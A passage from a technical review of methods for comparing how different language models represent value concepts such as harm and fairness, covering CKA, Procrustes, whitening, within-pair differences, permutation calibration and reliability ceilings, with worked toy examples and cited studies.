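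Murphy and Brostow tested the rotation on 300 held-out words. They rotated each word's vector from one model into another and added it to the receiving model's residual stream. At mid-depth, the word became the most likely of 2,500 candidates in 95.5% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector. They also measured how the probabilities of the other 2,499 words changed, since adding the vector for "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". These changes had a rank correlation with those produced by the receiving model's own vector of 0.78 at mid-depth and 0.72 in late layers. Rotations fitted on shuffled words gave correlations of zero or less. The best unrestricted linear map did only slightly better than the rotation, with 0.85 and 0.78.

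Rescaling each model's own axes before and after the rotation closed most of that remaining gap, giving 0.84 and 0.77. So these models seem to differ by roughly a rotation plus different amounts of stretch along their own axes, which is somewhere between the assumptions of Procrustes alignment and those of SVCCA.

Both sets of side effects come from the same receiving model, so these correlations show that the rotated vector lands close to that model's own vector for the word, but not that the two models associate the word with the same other words. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vector and compared the side effects between models, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.51.

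It is also unclear why a rotation works so well. RMSNorm permits only rotations and overall rescaling, but, as Murphy and Brostow point out, this constraint applies to each model separately, so it can't align two models with each other. In a test on image classifiers, replacing the normalisation step with another function did not make rotations work worse relative to the best linear map. The researchers conjecture that the models recover the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world.

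Their strongest evidence against shared text as the full explanation comes from 19 image classifiers that never saw any text. After a rotation was fitted on some class names, vectors from language models could steer the classifiers towards held-out classes, and the reverse also worked, for all 437 combinations of classifier and language model. The effect was only 23% as large as with the classifier's own vector, and 20% in the other direction. This result is little help for value concepts, because photographs can't be sorted as cleanly by whether they show "fair" as by whether they show "elephant".

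### From words to character traits

Another experiment by Murphy and Brostow studies behavioural traits, which are closer to values. They took four instruction-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families. For seven traits, they computed persona vectors, which are mean differences in activations on the models' replies. They then fitted rotations between the models on the activations of 6,000 isolated words, excluding the trait words and their stems, and used them to map the persona vectors from one model to another.

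Across 12 ordered pairs of models, the carried vector moved every testable trait in the same direction as the receiving model's own vector, with 57% of its effect on average (95% interval 38% to 78%). Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the alignment was fitted on single words and tested on whole replies.

The result comes from only four models, and their similar tuning as assistants may explain part of the match, as it may for refusal. Running the same test on harmfulness or Care vectors in base models would largely rule out that explanation.

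## Isolating one value concept from overall similarity

CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes similarity compare whole layers, but a value concept usually takes up only a small part of a layer. Two models can therefore score close to 1 even if they represent harm completely differently, or close to 0 even if they represent it similarly. Several methods can narrow the comparison to one concept, but researchers have tried few of them on values.

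### A layer with ten coordinates

Suppose each of two models has ten coordinates that are uncorrelated across a large set of texts. Nine are for background properties such as topic and style, and each has a variance of 10. The tenth separates harmful from harmless texts and has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 91.

Now suppose the models share the background exactly, but the second model's tenth coordinate tracks something unrelated to harm. In the CKA numerator, each shared coordinate adds the product of its two variances, which gives $9 \times 10 \times 10 = 900$. The denominator is $\sqrt{901}\times\sqrt{901} = 901$, so the score is $900/901$. For Procrustes similarity, each shared coordinate adds the square root of that product, so the score is $90/91$. The SVCCA score depends on the variance cutoff. Eight background coordinates hold 88% of the variance and nine hold 98.9%, so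 a 95% cutoff keeps all nine, drops the tenth and gives a perfect score. A 99% cutoff also keeps the tenth, and the mean of nine ones and a zero is 0.9.

If the models share only the concept, the same sums give the opposite result.

| What the models share | CKA | Procrustes $s$ | SVCCA, 95% cutoff | SVCCA, 99% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The background only | 900/901 (0.999) | 90/91 (0.989) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
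| The concept only | 1/901 (0.001) | 1/91 (0.011) | 0 | 0.1 |

Total disagreement about harm lowers CKA by 0.001, whereas debiased CKA between unrelated models typically varies by 0.007 by chance with 200 texts. SVCCA at the 99% cutoff is more sensitive to the disagreement, but only because the example has so few coordinates. With 500 kept axes, the same disagreement would lower the SVCCA score by 0.002.

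Models might really share a background and differ on a concept if the training data carries a weaker signal about the concept. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied this in small networks. They trained pairs of identical two-layer linear networks on separate noisy samples of the same task and derived the correlation between what the two networks learn. With twice as many training examples as input dimensions, it is

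$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR} + 1}$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. The correlation is 0.91 when the signal is ten times the noise and 0.09 when it is a tenth of the noise. Nonlinear networks also became more alike as the signal grew stronger, and in classification, wrong labels had the same effect as noise. People disagree more about what is fair than about whether a text concerns football, so fairness could plausibly recur less reliably than topic. Nobody has tested this in language models, though, and their training is very different from Umar and Laio's regression and classification tasks.

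### An average over every possible labelling

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain in another way why a whole-layer score says so little about one concept. They start with a single linear readout. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a list of labels for the $n$ texts, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. In the version of their analysis that leads to CKA, the best readout weights for the two models are

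$$\mathbf{w} = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{Y}^\top\mathbf{z}$$

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, $\mathbf{w}$ is half the mean difference, so it points in the same direction as the usual steering vector. One can then compare the readings that the two models give for the same texts:

$$\langle \mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{Y}\mathbf{v}\rangle = \tfrac{1}{n^2}\,\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{K}\mathbf{L}\,\mathbf{z}$$

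Harvey and colleagues then average over labellings in which each text's label is independent of the others. The result is proportional to $\langle\mathbf{K},\mathbf{L}\rangle_F$, the numerator of CKA, where $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{L}$ are the similarity tables from CKA. If the readout instead comes from ordinary least squares, which does not weight directions by their variance, the normalised average is the mean squared canonical correlation.

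So CKA measures how well the two models agree on average over all ways of labelling the texts. Almost all of these labellings are meaningless. With 200 texts there are $2^{200}$ ways to assign two labels, and "harmful or harmless" is one of them. The average also gives more weight to labellings that follow high-variance directions, which is why the background dominates in the example.

Harvey and colleagues show that if two suitably normalised representations have a small Procrustes distance, the average disagreement between their readouts must also be small. This guarantee again covers only the average. They also give formulas for the best and worst labellings, but these don't help here. In the ten-coordinate example, the best labelling follows the background, and the worst is one that neither model represents.

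Experiments on image models show that a whole-layer similarity score can reveal little about one readout. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) trained linear probes on eight vision models to predict a physical measurement. Across the 28 pairs of models, CKA had no detectable correlation with the difference in probe accuracy ($\rho = 0.03$, $p = 0.88$). SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of only 0.412, but the shares of variance their probes explained were within 0.008 of each other. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a much higher CKA, 0.881, but a larger gap, 0.033. However, equal accuracy is weak evidence of a shared concept, because two probes can succeed equally often on different examples.

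### Comparing one readout

The obvious remedy is to compare readouts for one chosen $\mathbf{z}$ instead of averaging, which Harvey and colleagues suggest may suit hypothesis-driven studies. It would also suit harm if one direction is enough to separate safe from unsafe, as Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. In the example, the two models' readings for harm have an inner product of 0 when the models share only the background, and a cosine of 1 when they share only the concept.

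This depends on the harm labels being uncorrelated with the shared background. Suppose they have a correlation of just 0.1 with one background coordinate, perhaps because the harmful texts are slightly longer. That coordinate adds about a third as much to the first model's mean difference as harm does, but it has ten times the variance, so the two contribute equally to the variance of the model's readings. The cosine between the two models' readings then rises from 0 to 0.71, even though the second model still doesn't represent harm. With 200 unmatched texts, a typical chance correlation is 0.07. Matched twins prevent this problem by keeping the background the same in both groups. A least-squares readout reduces it by discounting high-variance directions, which lowers the cosine to 0.1.

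The researcher also has to compute the weights on some texts and compare the readings on others. If the researcher uses the same 200 texts for both, each text's own label affects its reading, so mean-difference readings from two unrelated sets of 4,096 random coordinates have a cosine of about 0.95.

Two accurate readouts will agree even on new texts because both follow the labels. This agreement shows only that the concept can be decoded from each model. A stricter test subtracts the average reading of the harmful texts and of the harmless texts from the readings in each group, then checks whether the models still agree. If both give a higher reading to a request for help with poisoning than to one for help with shoplifting, they share something about harm beyond the distinction between harmful and harmless.

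### Scoring only a contrast set

An easier approach is to keep the usual metric and change the texts it is computed on. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) did this with models trained on artificial grammars from different random seeds, computing CKA separately for full sequences and for sequences from one part of the grammar. It also warns that CKA doesn't identify which features the models share.

A set of harmful and harmless twins is the natural choice for values, but topic remains a large source of variance when the twins are pooled. Each twin matches its partner in topic, but the pairs cover different topics, such as embezzlement and explosives. In the example, the background variance would have to fall thirtyfold, from 10 to 1/3, before the concept made up half of the maximum CKA numerator. Using a single topic would achieve that, but the result would then apply only to that topic.

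A contrast set can also make the concept too prominent. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a study of vision models, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual items, and that categories dominate whenever the items span many of them. In that study, the models with the lowest capacity matched most closely under CKA. Harmful and harmless texts could likewise form distant clusters that push CKA towards 1. The score would then show little more than successful probes on both models would.

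Researchers can also hold the concept fixed and vary the text around it. Hu and colleagues followed single words through many Wikipedia passages and found that both the way a word's activation varies between passages and the way different words relate were similar across models. The similarity was substantially higher with real passages than with scrambled ones, and higher than with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the words around it. The gap widened in later layers, so word statistics alone don't explain the similarity. A study of values could use the same control with words such as "fair" and "cruel".

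### Comparing the differences within pairs

Subtracting each harmless text's activation from that of its harmful counterpart removes whatever the two share, including the topic. The differences still contain useful information. *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast*, a forum post about finding a model's representation of truth without labels, says that standard statistical methods applied to such differences work almost as well as a specialised search.

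The trouble comes when one applies CKA to the differences, because of its centering step. For ordinary activations, centering leaves the gap between harmful and harmless intact. For differences, it subtracts the average difference, which is the concept vector itself. If every pair differs by exactly 2 along the harm coordinate, nothing of harm remains, and the score compares only the leftover mismatches between twins. (Representational similarity analysis, an older method that compares distances between items, usually has no centering step, as Williams (2025) notes in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, but it has the same blind spot if the distances are Euclidean. Removing the same vector from every difference doesn't change the distances between them.)

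Leaving out the centering creates a worse problem. Suppose the nine background coordinates still vary between twins, with a variance of 0.2 each in the differences. CKA between the two models is then about 0.98, even if these leftover differences are unrelated. It would also be 0.98 if one model's differences came from harmful and harmless texts and the other's from computer code and ordinary prose. The score is high because each model shifts consistently across its own pairs, so shuffling the pairs would not lower it. Reversing the order of half the pairs doesn't help either, because both models would then share the researcher's pattern of reversals.

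A centred score can still be used to test whether the shift from harmless to harmful varies in the same way in both models. For example, the shift for embezzlement might resemble the shift for money laundering more than the shift for poisoning in both models. Comparing the models' average shifts requires a map between the models, fitted on other texts.

Gao (2026), in *Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures*, applied kernel alignment to within-pair differences in six concept domains to separate concept-specific similarity from general similarity between models. Standard CKA did not separate the two to a statistically significant degree. The difference-based score did so in five domains ($p \leq 0.017$), but its result for safety was not significant ($p = 0.08$).

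The safety result matters most here because safety is the domain closest to a value concept. If the models had no concept-specific similarity, a result at least this strong would still occur about 8% of the time. The result is too weak to establish that the models share a representation of safety, but it is not evidence that they represent safety differently. It also doesn't show that safety recurs less than the other concepts, because the difference between a significant and a nonsignificant result may not itself be significant. A strict correction for six tests would require $p$ below about 0.008, so some of the other five might not pass either.

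Gao reports near-perfect functional transfer between the models, even though their geometry was only moderately similar. These findings are compatible because a classifier for one concept needs only one direction to line up, while the geometric score also depends on how the differences vary from pair to pair. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* similarly says of its own results that reducing many dimensions to one or a few makes some functional agreement almost inevitable. Gao therefore recommends using the score to sort pairs of models and spot outliers, not to predict how accurately a concept will transfer. The score identified Gemma models as unusual with an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

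Two of Gao's domains, code versus ordinary language and reasoning versus recall, used no system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. This suggests that the safety contrast relied on them. If so, the differences would partly reflect how the models respond to being told to behave safely. Anyone repeating the test on values should use twin texts without system prompts and report whether the differences are centred when the score is calculated.

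### Whitening first

Whitening rescales the activations so that every principal axis has a variance of 1. In the ten-coordinate example, it changes CKA from 0.999 to 0.9 when the models share only the background, and from 0.001 to 0.1 when they share only the concept. The concept now counts as much as any other coordinate, but it is still only one of ten. A real layer has thousands of coordinates, so whitening has to be combined with a narrower choice of texts.

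*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) combined them to compare transformers with state-space models such as Mamba. State-space models compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, while transformers use attention to access individual tokens. A single direction also dominates the variance in transformer activations, while the variance in state-space models is spread much more evenly. This difference alone would lower ordinary CKA between them.

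To remove that effect, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz estimated the covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ of each layer from about 10,000 tokens of general educational web text and multiplied the activations by $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1/2}$. They then computed CKA separately for the general text and for each of 41 types of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. For the facts, they used the activation at the last token of the answer in a Wikipedia sentence. They didn't whiten each type of fact separately, because that would equalise the variance within each type and erase the structure they wanted to compare. For values, too, the whitening should be estimated from general text, not from the contrast set.

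Whitened CKA between Pythia-1.4B, a transformer, and Mamba-1.4B was low over general text and much higher within single types of fact. Without whitening, CKA was 0.78 within types of fact and 0.52 over general text, averaged over each layer's best match in the other model. Two models can therefore look rather different overall and still arrange a specific kind of content in similar ways.

Finite-sample bias may account for part of the contrast after whitening. These models have 2,048 coordinates, so evenly spread random numbers would have a CKA of about 0.17 for 10,000 tokens but 0.67 for 1,000 facts. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz checked that the scores barely changed between random samples, but that check can't rule out a bias that affects all samples of the same size equally. Bias is less likely to explain the unwhitened result, because a transformer with one dominant direction has few effective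 dimensions, which makes the CKA expected by chance low.

A simpler explanation for some of the similarity is that many facts of one type share an answer. If several sentences about continents end with the token "Europe", both models may group them just because they contain the same word. Similarly, both models might group texts about harm just because they contain the word "kill".

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested whether the dominant direction in transformers carries more factual information. They removed the top principal components for each type of fact and trained probes on what remained. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in both kinds of model, even though those components account for far more of the variance in the transformer. So the direction that most influences ordinary CKA doesn't necessarily encode the concepts.

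Whitening also amplifies low-variance directions that contain mostly noise or differ between training runs. Like SVCCA, it requires many more texts than coordinates. Whitening on 200 moral scenarios alone would make any two models match perfectly, because there would be fewer texts than coordinates.

### Comparing concept regions one by one

All the methods so far start from a concept the researcher has chosen. Alternatively, an algorithm can find groups of inputs in each model, and the researcher can then check which groups recur. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) introduced such a method for image models in *Beyond Scalars*. It treats a concept as a curved region of the activation space, called a manifold, and breaks down the similarity between two models by concept.

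Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, adapted this method to language models. They collected activations for 100,000 token positions from 5,000 Wikipedia sentences, compressed them to 50 dimensions, and looked for dense clusters. Each token $i$ receives a list $\mathbf{p}_i$ of its degrees of membership in the clusters. The similarity of two tokens in one model is then

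$$m_{ij} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_j\|_1$$

which is 1 if they belong to the same clusters and 0 if they belong fully to different ones. The alignment score between two models is 1 minus the average of $|m_{ij} - m'_{ij}|$ over all pairs of tokens. The models needn't have the same number of clusters, and the researcher doesn't have to pair them up.

Across nine model checkpoints, Qwen3 models of different sizes matched strongly, but models from different families matched only weakly. Ordinary linear CKA also missed a block structure within Qwen3-8B that the cluster-based score revealed, because CKA was close to its maximum between many layers. In a separate comparison of training stages, the largest change was between the base model and the model after its first round of instruction tuning.

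These scores need a baseline because unrelated clusterings can also score high. In a typical layer, about 55% of tokens belonged to no cluster. If these tokens have zero membership in every cluster, the formula treats any two of them as identical. Two unrelated clusterings with many small clusters and 55% of tokens unassigned would then score about 0.63.

The method also probably wouldn't find a value concept. In the ten-coordinate example, harm accounts for only 1/91 of the average squared distance between texts, so a clustering algorithm would group texts by the background. Harm may well be a direction that runs through many clusters, with more and less harmful texts in each. Specht and colleagues had a language model label the clusters in two of the models. The labels were about syntax, meaning or both, and they reported no clusters for values.

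*From Stories to Features* (2026) also compares concepts one by one, but represents each with a vector instead of a cluster. It covers 1,036 concepts in three models, including some related to values, such as reliability and corporate secrecy. Agreement across the whole table of cosines could hide a few concepts that differ, so the study takes each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 and compares them between models. It concludes that any one of the three models can stand in for the others on broad questions about which concepts are neighbours. However, two models could place reliability near the same concepts and still use it differently.

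### Evidence on values so far

| Method | What researchers have tried it on | Evidence on values |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing one readout | A mathematical analysis | None yet |
| Restricting the texts | Artificial grammars; words in many passages | None specific to values |
| Comparing within-pair differences | Six concept domains | Safety only, $p = 0.08$ |
| Whitening before CKA | 41 types of fact | None |
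| Comparing discovered regions | Image models; tokens from Wikipedia | None reported |
| Comparing each concept's cosines | 1,036 concepts in three models | Some value-related concepts among them |

Comparing one readout looks the most promising for values because it targets the chosen concept directly and can retain the mean difference. It also requires no new data. For example, Yu and colleagues' moral vignettes are already labelled and include a little over 200 texts per category, enough to compute the weights on half the texts and compare two models' readings on the other half.

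## Setting baselines and checking a metric on known cases

A score for a value concept means little unless it is compared with the score that unrelated models would get and the highest score that noisy data would allow. It also helps to try the metric on cases where researchers already know the answer.

### Permutation calibration

Formulas for the chance level exist for only a few metrics, such as CKA. Gröger and colleagues describe a procedure that works for any of them:

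1. Compute the score $s_{\text{obs}}$ with the texts correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's activation table, so that the first model's activation for a text lines up with the second model's activation for some other text. Recompute the score, and repeat this $K$ times with new shuffles.
3. Sort the $K$ shuffled scores and the observed one from lowest to highest. The critical value $\tau$ is the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false positives. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 200 shuffles, that is the 191st of 201 scores.
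4. Rescale the observed score so that the critical value becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at its maximum of 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Shuffling removes only the correspondence between the two models' texts. Each model keeps its width, outlier coordinates and arrangement of the texts, so the shuffled scores have the same biases as the observed score.

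The rescaling matters most when the chance level is high. Suppose two models each have 4,096 evenly spread coordinates and would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited texts. With 200 texts, their standard CKA is about 0.965, barely above the 0.953 that unrelated models would score, but their rescaled score is about 0.25. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of texts, standard CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider, even if the true similarity is low. They also found that calibrated CKA closely matches the debiased estimator.

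The shuffled scores also give a $p$-value. If $b$ of the $K$ shuffled scores are at least as high as the observed score, then $p = (b+1)/(K+1)$, which can't go below about 0.005 with 200 shuffles. The design described earlier compares twelve cross-family pairs of models, and a strict correction for twelve tests requires $p$ of about 0.004 or less. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 shuffles. Gröger and colleagues needed 20 milliseconds per layer pair to run 200 shuffles of linear CKA on a single graphics card.

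The procedure assumes that the texts are interchangeable, but paired texts are not. If each of 200 harmful requests has a harmless twin, the researcher should shuffle the pairs as blocks. Shuffling all 400 texts separately would treat them as independent observations and could make a chance result look significant.

### Taking the best of many layers

Many studies report only the best score over all pairs of layers, which inflates it, as noted earlier. If chance scores have a mean of $\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over $M$ layer pairs is at most

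$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. If the chance scores of the 896 layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. For the correlation between two models' harm readings on 200 texts, one standard deviation is about 0.07, so the best layer pair would reach about 0.22 by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but deeper models still get more attempts.

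A researcher who picks the best of the 896 layer pairs has to repeat the whole search under shuffling. Calibrating each pair separately is not enough, because about 45 pairs would pass by chance at $\alpha = 0.05$. In each round, the researcher shuffles the texts once, applies that same shuffle to every layer of the second model, computes all 896 scores and keeps the highest. After 200 rounds, the critical value comes from these 200 maxima together with the observed one.

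Using one shuffle for all layers matters because a model's layers are correlated, so their chance scores tend to rise and fall together. Separate shuffles would remove this correlation and usually set the critical value too high. Any other choice that a researcher makes after looking at the scores, such as the token position, also has to be repeated in the search on each shuffled dataset.

### The chance level of neighbour overlap

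Neighbour overlap, the share of a text's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common, has a simpler chance level. Each text has $n-1$ possible neighbours. If the models are unrelated, each of its neighbours in the first model has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being a neighbour in the second, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

With 10 neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is 0.05 for 200 texts and 0.01 for 1,000. This baseline does not depend on the models' width, which makes overlap convenient for comparing models of different sizes.

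Overlap scores are harder to compare when they come from text sets of different sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that with more texts, a text's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the score depends on finer distinctions and can fall even though the models have not changed. In their tests, overlap stayed roughly stable when $k$, the number of neighbours, grew in proportion to the number of texts. A researcher who uses 10 neighbours for 200 moral scenarios would therefore use 50 for 1,000.

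### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues used their procedure to re-test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They used 1,024 captioned images to compare 204 pairs of models, each made up of one language model and one vision model. For every pair, they kept the best score over all layers, as Huh and colleagues had done. Then they measured how strongly each metric's scores correlated with the language model's capability.

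| Metric | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart the items are. In support of this, CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which depends on exact distances between close neighbours, was near 1 before calibration and mostly indistinguishable from chance afterwards.

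Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about CKA, arguing that the trend can disappear because of how the procedure handles the maximum over layers. The chance level of that maximum grows with the number of effective dimensions, so it can differ between models. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the properties of each model on its own. When they compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. The result for debiased CKA in the table fits their argument. The average chance level of debiased CKA for a single pair of layers is zero at any width, so width alone can't explain why its trend vanished.

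Whether models converge in overall structure remains open. The re-test compared vision models with language models, and two language models may well share more structure than such a pair. A study of values can avoid the dispute by choosing in advance which layers to compare.

### Why beating a shuffled pairing is not enough

Although the trends weakened, all 204 pairs scored significantly above the shuffled pairing on both CKA and neighbour overlap. Most had a $p$-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. Some of these pairs matched a language model with a vision model trained only on images. If models this different pass the shuffle test, practically any two competent language models will too.

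Shuffling the pairing removes every kind of correspondence, including topic, length, style and language. Two models that both group texts about poison together will score above this baseline, whether or not they share a representation of poisoning as wrong. In the ten-coordinate example from the previous section, CKA was 0.999 even though the models had nothing in common on harm, and shuffled pairings would score far lower. A significant result against this baseline shows that the two models process the texts in related ways. A claim about values needs a baseline that keeps that general similarity and removes only the correspondence on the concept being tested.

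### Baselines for a single concept

A researcher can shuffle the pairing only within groups of texts that share a topic and a label, so that a harmful request about fraud is swapped only with other harmful requests about fraud. This shuffle preserves any similarity in how the models represent topics and the harmful–harmless distinction. A score above the shuffled baseline therefore shows that the models also share finer distinctions, such as which frauds are worse. Length or style could still explain the higher score unless the researcher controls for them. The groups can't be too small, because if each has only two texts, a shuffle leaves half the groups unchanged on average.

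Shuffling the labels instead tests the distinction between harmful and harmless itself. With twins, the researcher randomly swaps the two labels within some of the pairs and repeats the analysis. Topic stays balanced because both twins share it. Both models should get the same swaps. Otherwise their mean differences are unlikely to match, and the real labels will exceed the baseline too easily. With identical swaps, the researcher compares the models' agreement about harm with their agreement about an arbitrary division of the same texts. Similar models may agree quite well on arbitrary divisions, so this baseline can be high. If agreement about harm does not exceed it, the models may still share the concept, but no more than they share everything else about these texts.

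Matched concepts without moral content are a more natural comparison. The study of OLMo-2 1B described at the start used six, and a probe could classify all six perfectly. Controls could include past against present tense, formal against informal wording, or indoor against outdoor scenes. Each control needs the same number of text pairs as harm and a similar gap between its two groups relative to the spread within them, because a larger gap gives a less noisy mean difference. If harm transfers between two models with a score of 0.6, and the controls score between 0.5 and 0.7, harm recurs about as well as the controls. Showing that harm recurs unusually well, at $p = 0.05$, would require it to score higher than all of 19 controls.

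Random directions are the easiest baseline to generate, but they can easily be too weak. If one samples directions uniformly from all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the 95th percentile of their absolute cosine with a fixed vector is only about 0.03. Reblitz-Richardson's chance level for two directions in the same model had a 95th percentile of 0.51, which is consistent with about 15 effective dimensions. Random directions therefore have to be sampled to match the variance of the actual activations.

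Untrained models show how much of a match comes from the architecture and the words alone. Gröger and colleagues passed random noise through unrelated random networks, and standard CKA rose with width while the calibrated score stayed at zero. But real texts contain repeated words, and an untrained transformer gives the same word the same starting vector every time. Two untrained models can therefore both place texts that share words close together, which is enough to score above a shuffled pairing. If they also agree on harmful and harmless texts, vocabulary alone is probably enough to separate the two groups in the contrast set.

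### The highest score that noise allows

A mean difference from a few hundred texts is only an estimate, so even two models with the same concept would not match perfectly. Split-half reliability measures how much this matters. The researcher divides the texts at random into two halves, computes the mean difference in each half within one model, and takes the cosine $r$ between the two results. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing then gives the reliability of the vector from all the texts:

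$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the estimation errors in models A and B are independent, the highest expected cosine between their vectors after a perfect map is $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$. For example, if the halves have a cosine of 0.6 in A and 0.8 in B, the reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.89, and the ceiling is 0.82. An observed cosine of 0.5 would be about 61% of that ceiling.

The errors are probably not independent, because both models' vectors are usually computed from the same texts. If the harmful texts are unusually gory, both vectors will partly encode gore, and the observed cosine may exceed the supposed ceiling. To avoid this, the researcher can compute A's vector from one half of the texts and B's from the other. The ceiling is then $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, or 0.69 in the example.

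Concepts that account for little of a layer's variance need more texts. Suppose the gap between harmful and harmless texts accounts for 1% of the variance and the texts are not matched. With 100 texts of each kind in each half, $r$ would be about 0.67, and with 400, about 0.89. Using twins raises $r$ because differences in topic cancel out.

Split-half reliability covers only the noise from the choice of test texts. Training adds noise of its own, as Umar and Laio found with their pairs of linear networks. The formula given earlier holds for twice as many training examples as input dimensions. In general, the correlation $\rho$ between what two networks learn depends on the ratio $\alpha$ of examples to dimensions (not the false-positive rate above):

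$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1)$$

When signal and noise are equally strong, the correlation is 0.8 with five times as many examples as dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.17 with half as many. Alignment is therefore weakest near the interpolation threshold, the point where the network can only just fit every training example exactly. Umar and Laio saw a similar dip in nonlinear networks and in classification tasks with real data. They also found that networks that did better on new data were not necessarily more alike.

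Two networks can therefore learn from the same underlying rule and look almost unrelated. It isn't clear where language models would fall on this curve, so it makes sense to measure the effect directly with models that differ only in their seed. If two such models match on fairness with a score of 0.6, then 0.55 between Llama and Qwen is close to the realistic maximum, although it looks mediocre on a scale from 0 to 1.

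### Matching layers across seeds

Reseeded models also provide a case with a fairly clear right answer, because layer 7 of one model should resemble the other's layer 7 more than the other's layer 3 or layer 11. Kornblith and colleagues used this test on image networks in 2019, and CKA did better than metrics based on canonical correlation. Han, Poggio and Cheung chose CKA for *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) partly because it had shown strong layer correspondence.

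Ding and colleagues ran a version with language models in 2021. They compared five pairs of 12-layer BERT models, with a different seed for each model in a pair. Under projection-weighted CCA, the two copies of layer 7 were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in its own model, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the layer. CKA distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first model, a gap of three layers. Procrustes distance did so only at a gap of four or five layers.

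Passing this test does not make a metric suitable for value concepts, because adjacent layers differ in many ways at once and a metric dominated by the largest directions can pass easily. In their second experiment, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then checked how much they had to delete before each metric showed a larger change than a new seed would cause.

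| Metric | Share of components deleted before the change exceeds that of a new seed | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA changed noticeably. Sentiment is closer to a value concept than most of what this literature tests, and a model could lose the concept of harm in the same way without much effect on CKA.

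### Do metrics track differences in function?

Ding and colleagues turned these two intuitions into a benchmark. They collected many versions of a representation, took the one with the best probe accuracy as a reference, and measured how far every other version was from it, both in accuracy and according to the metric. A good metric should rank the versions in roughly the same order as the accuracy gap does. The table gives the rank correlations for the language models.

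| What varies | What the researchers measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for whether a passage answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
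| Both seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance scores highest only on the antonyms, but it is never far behind the best metric. Its average is 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA. Ding and colleagues attribute this consistency to how the metrics weight directions. As shown earlier, Procrustes distance lies between CKA, which mostly reflects the axes along which activations vary most, and CCA, which ignores how much they vary along each axis.

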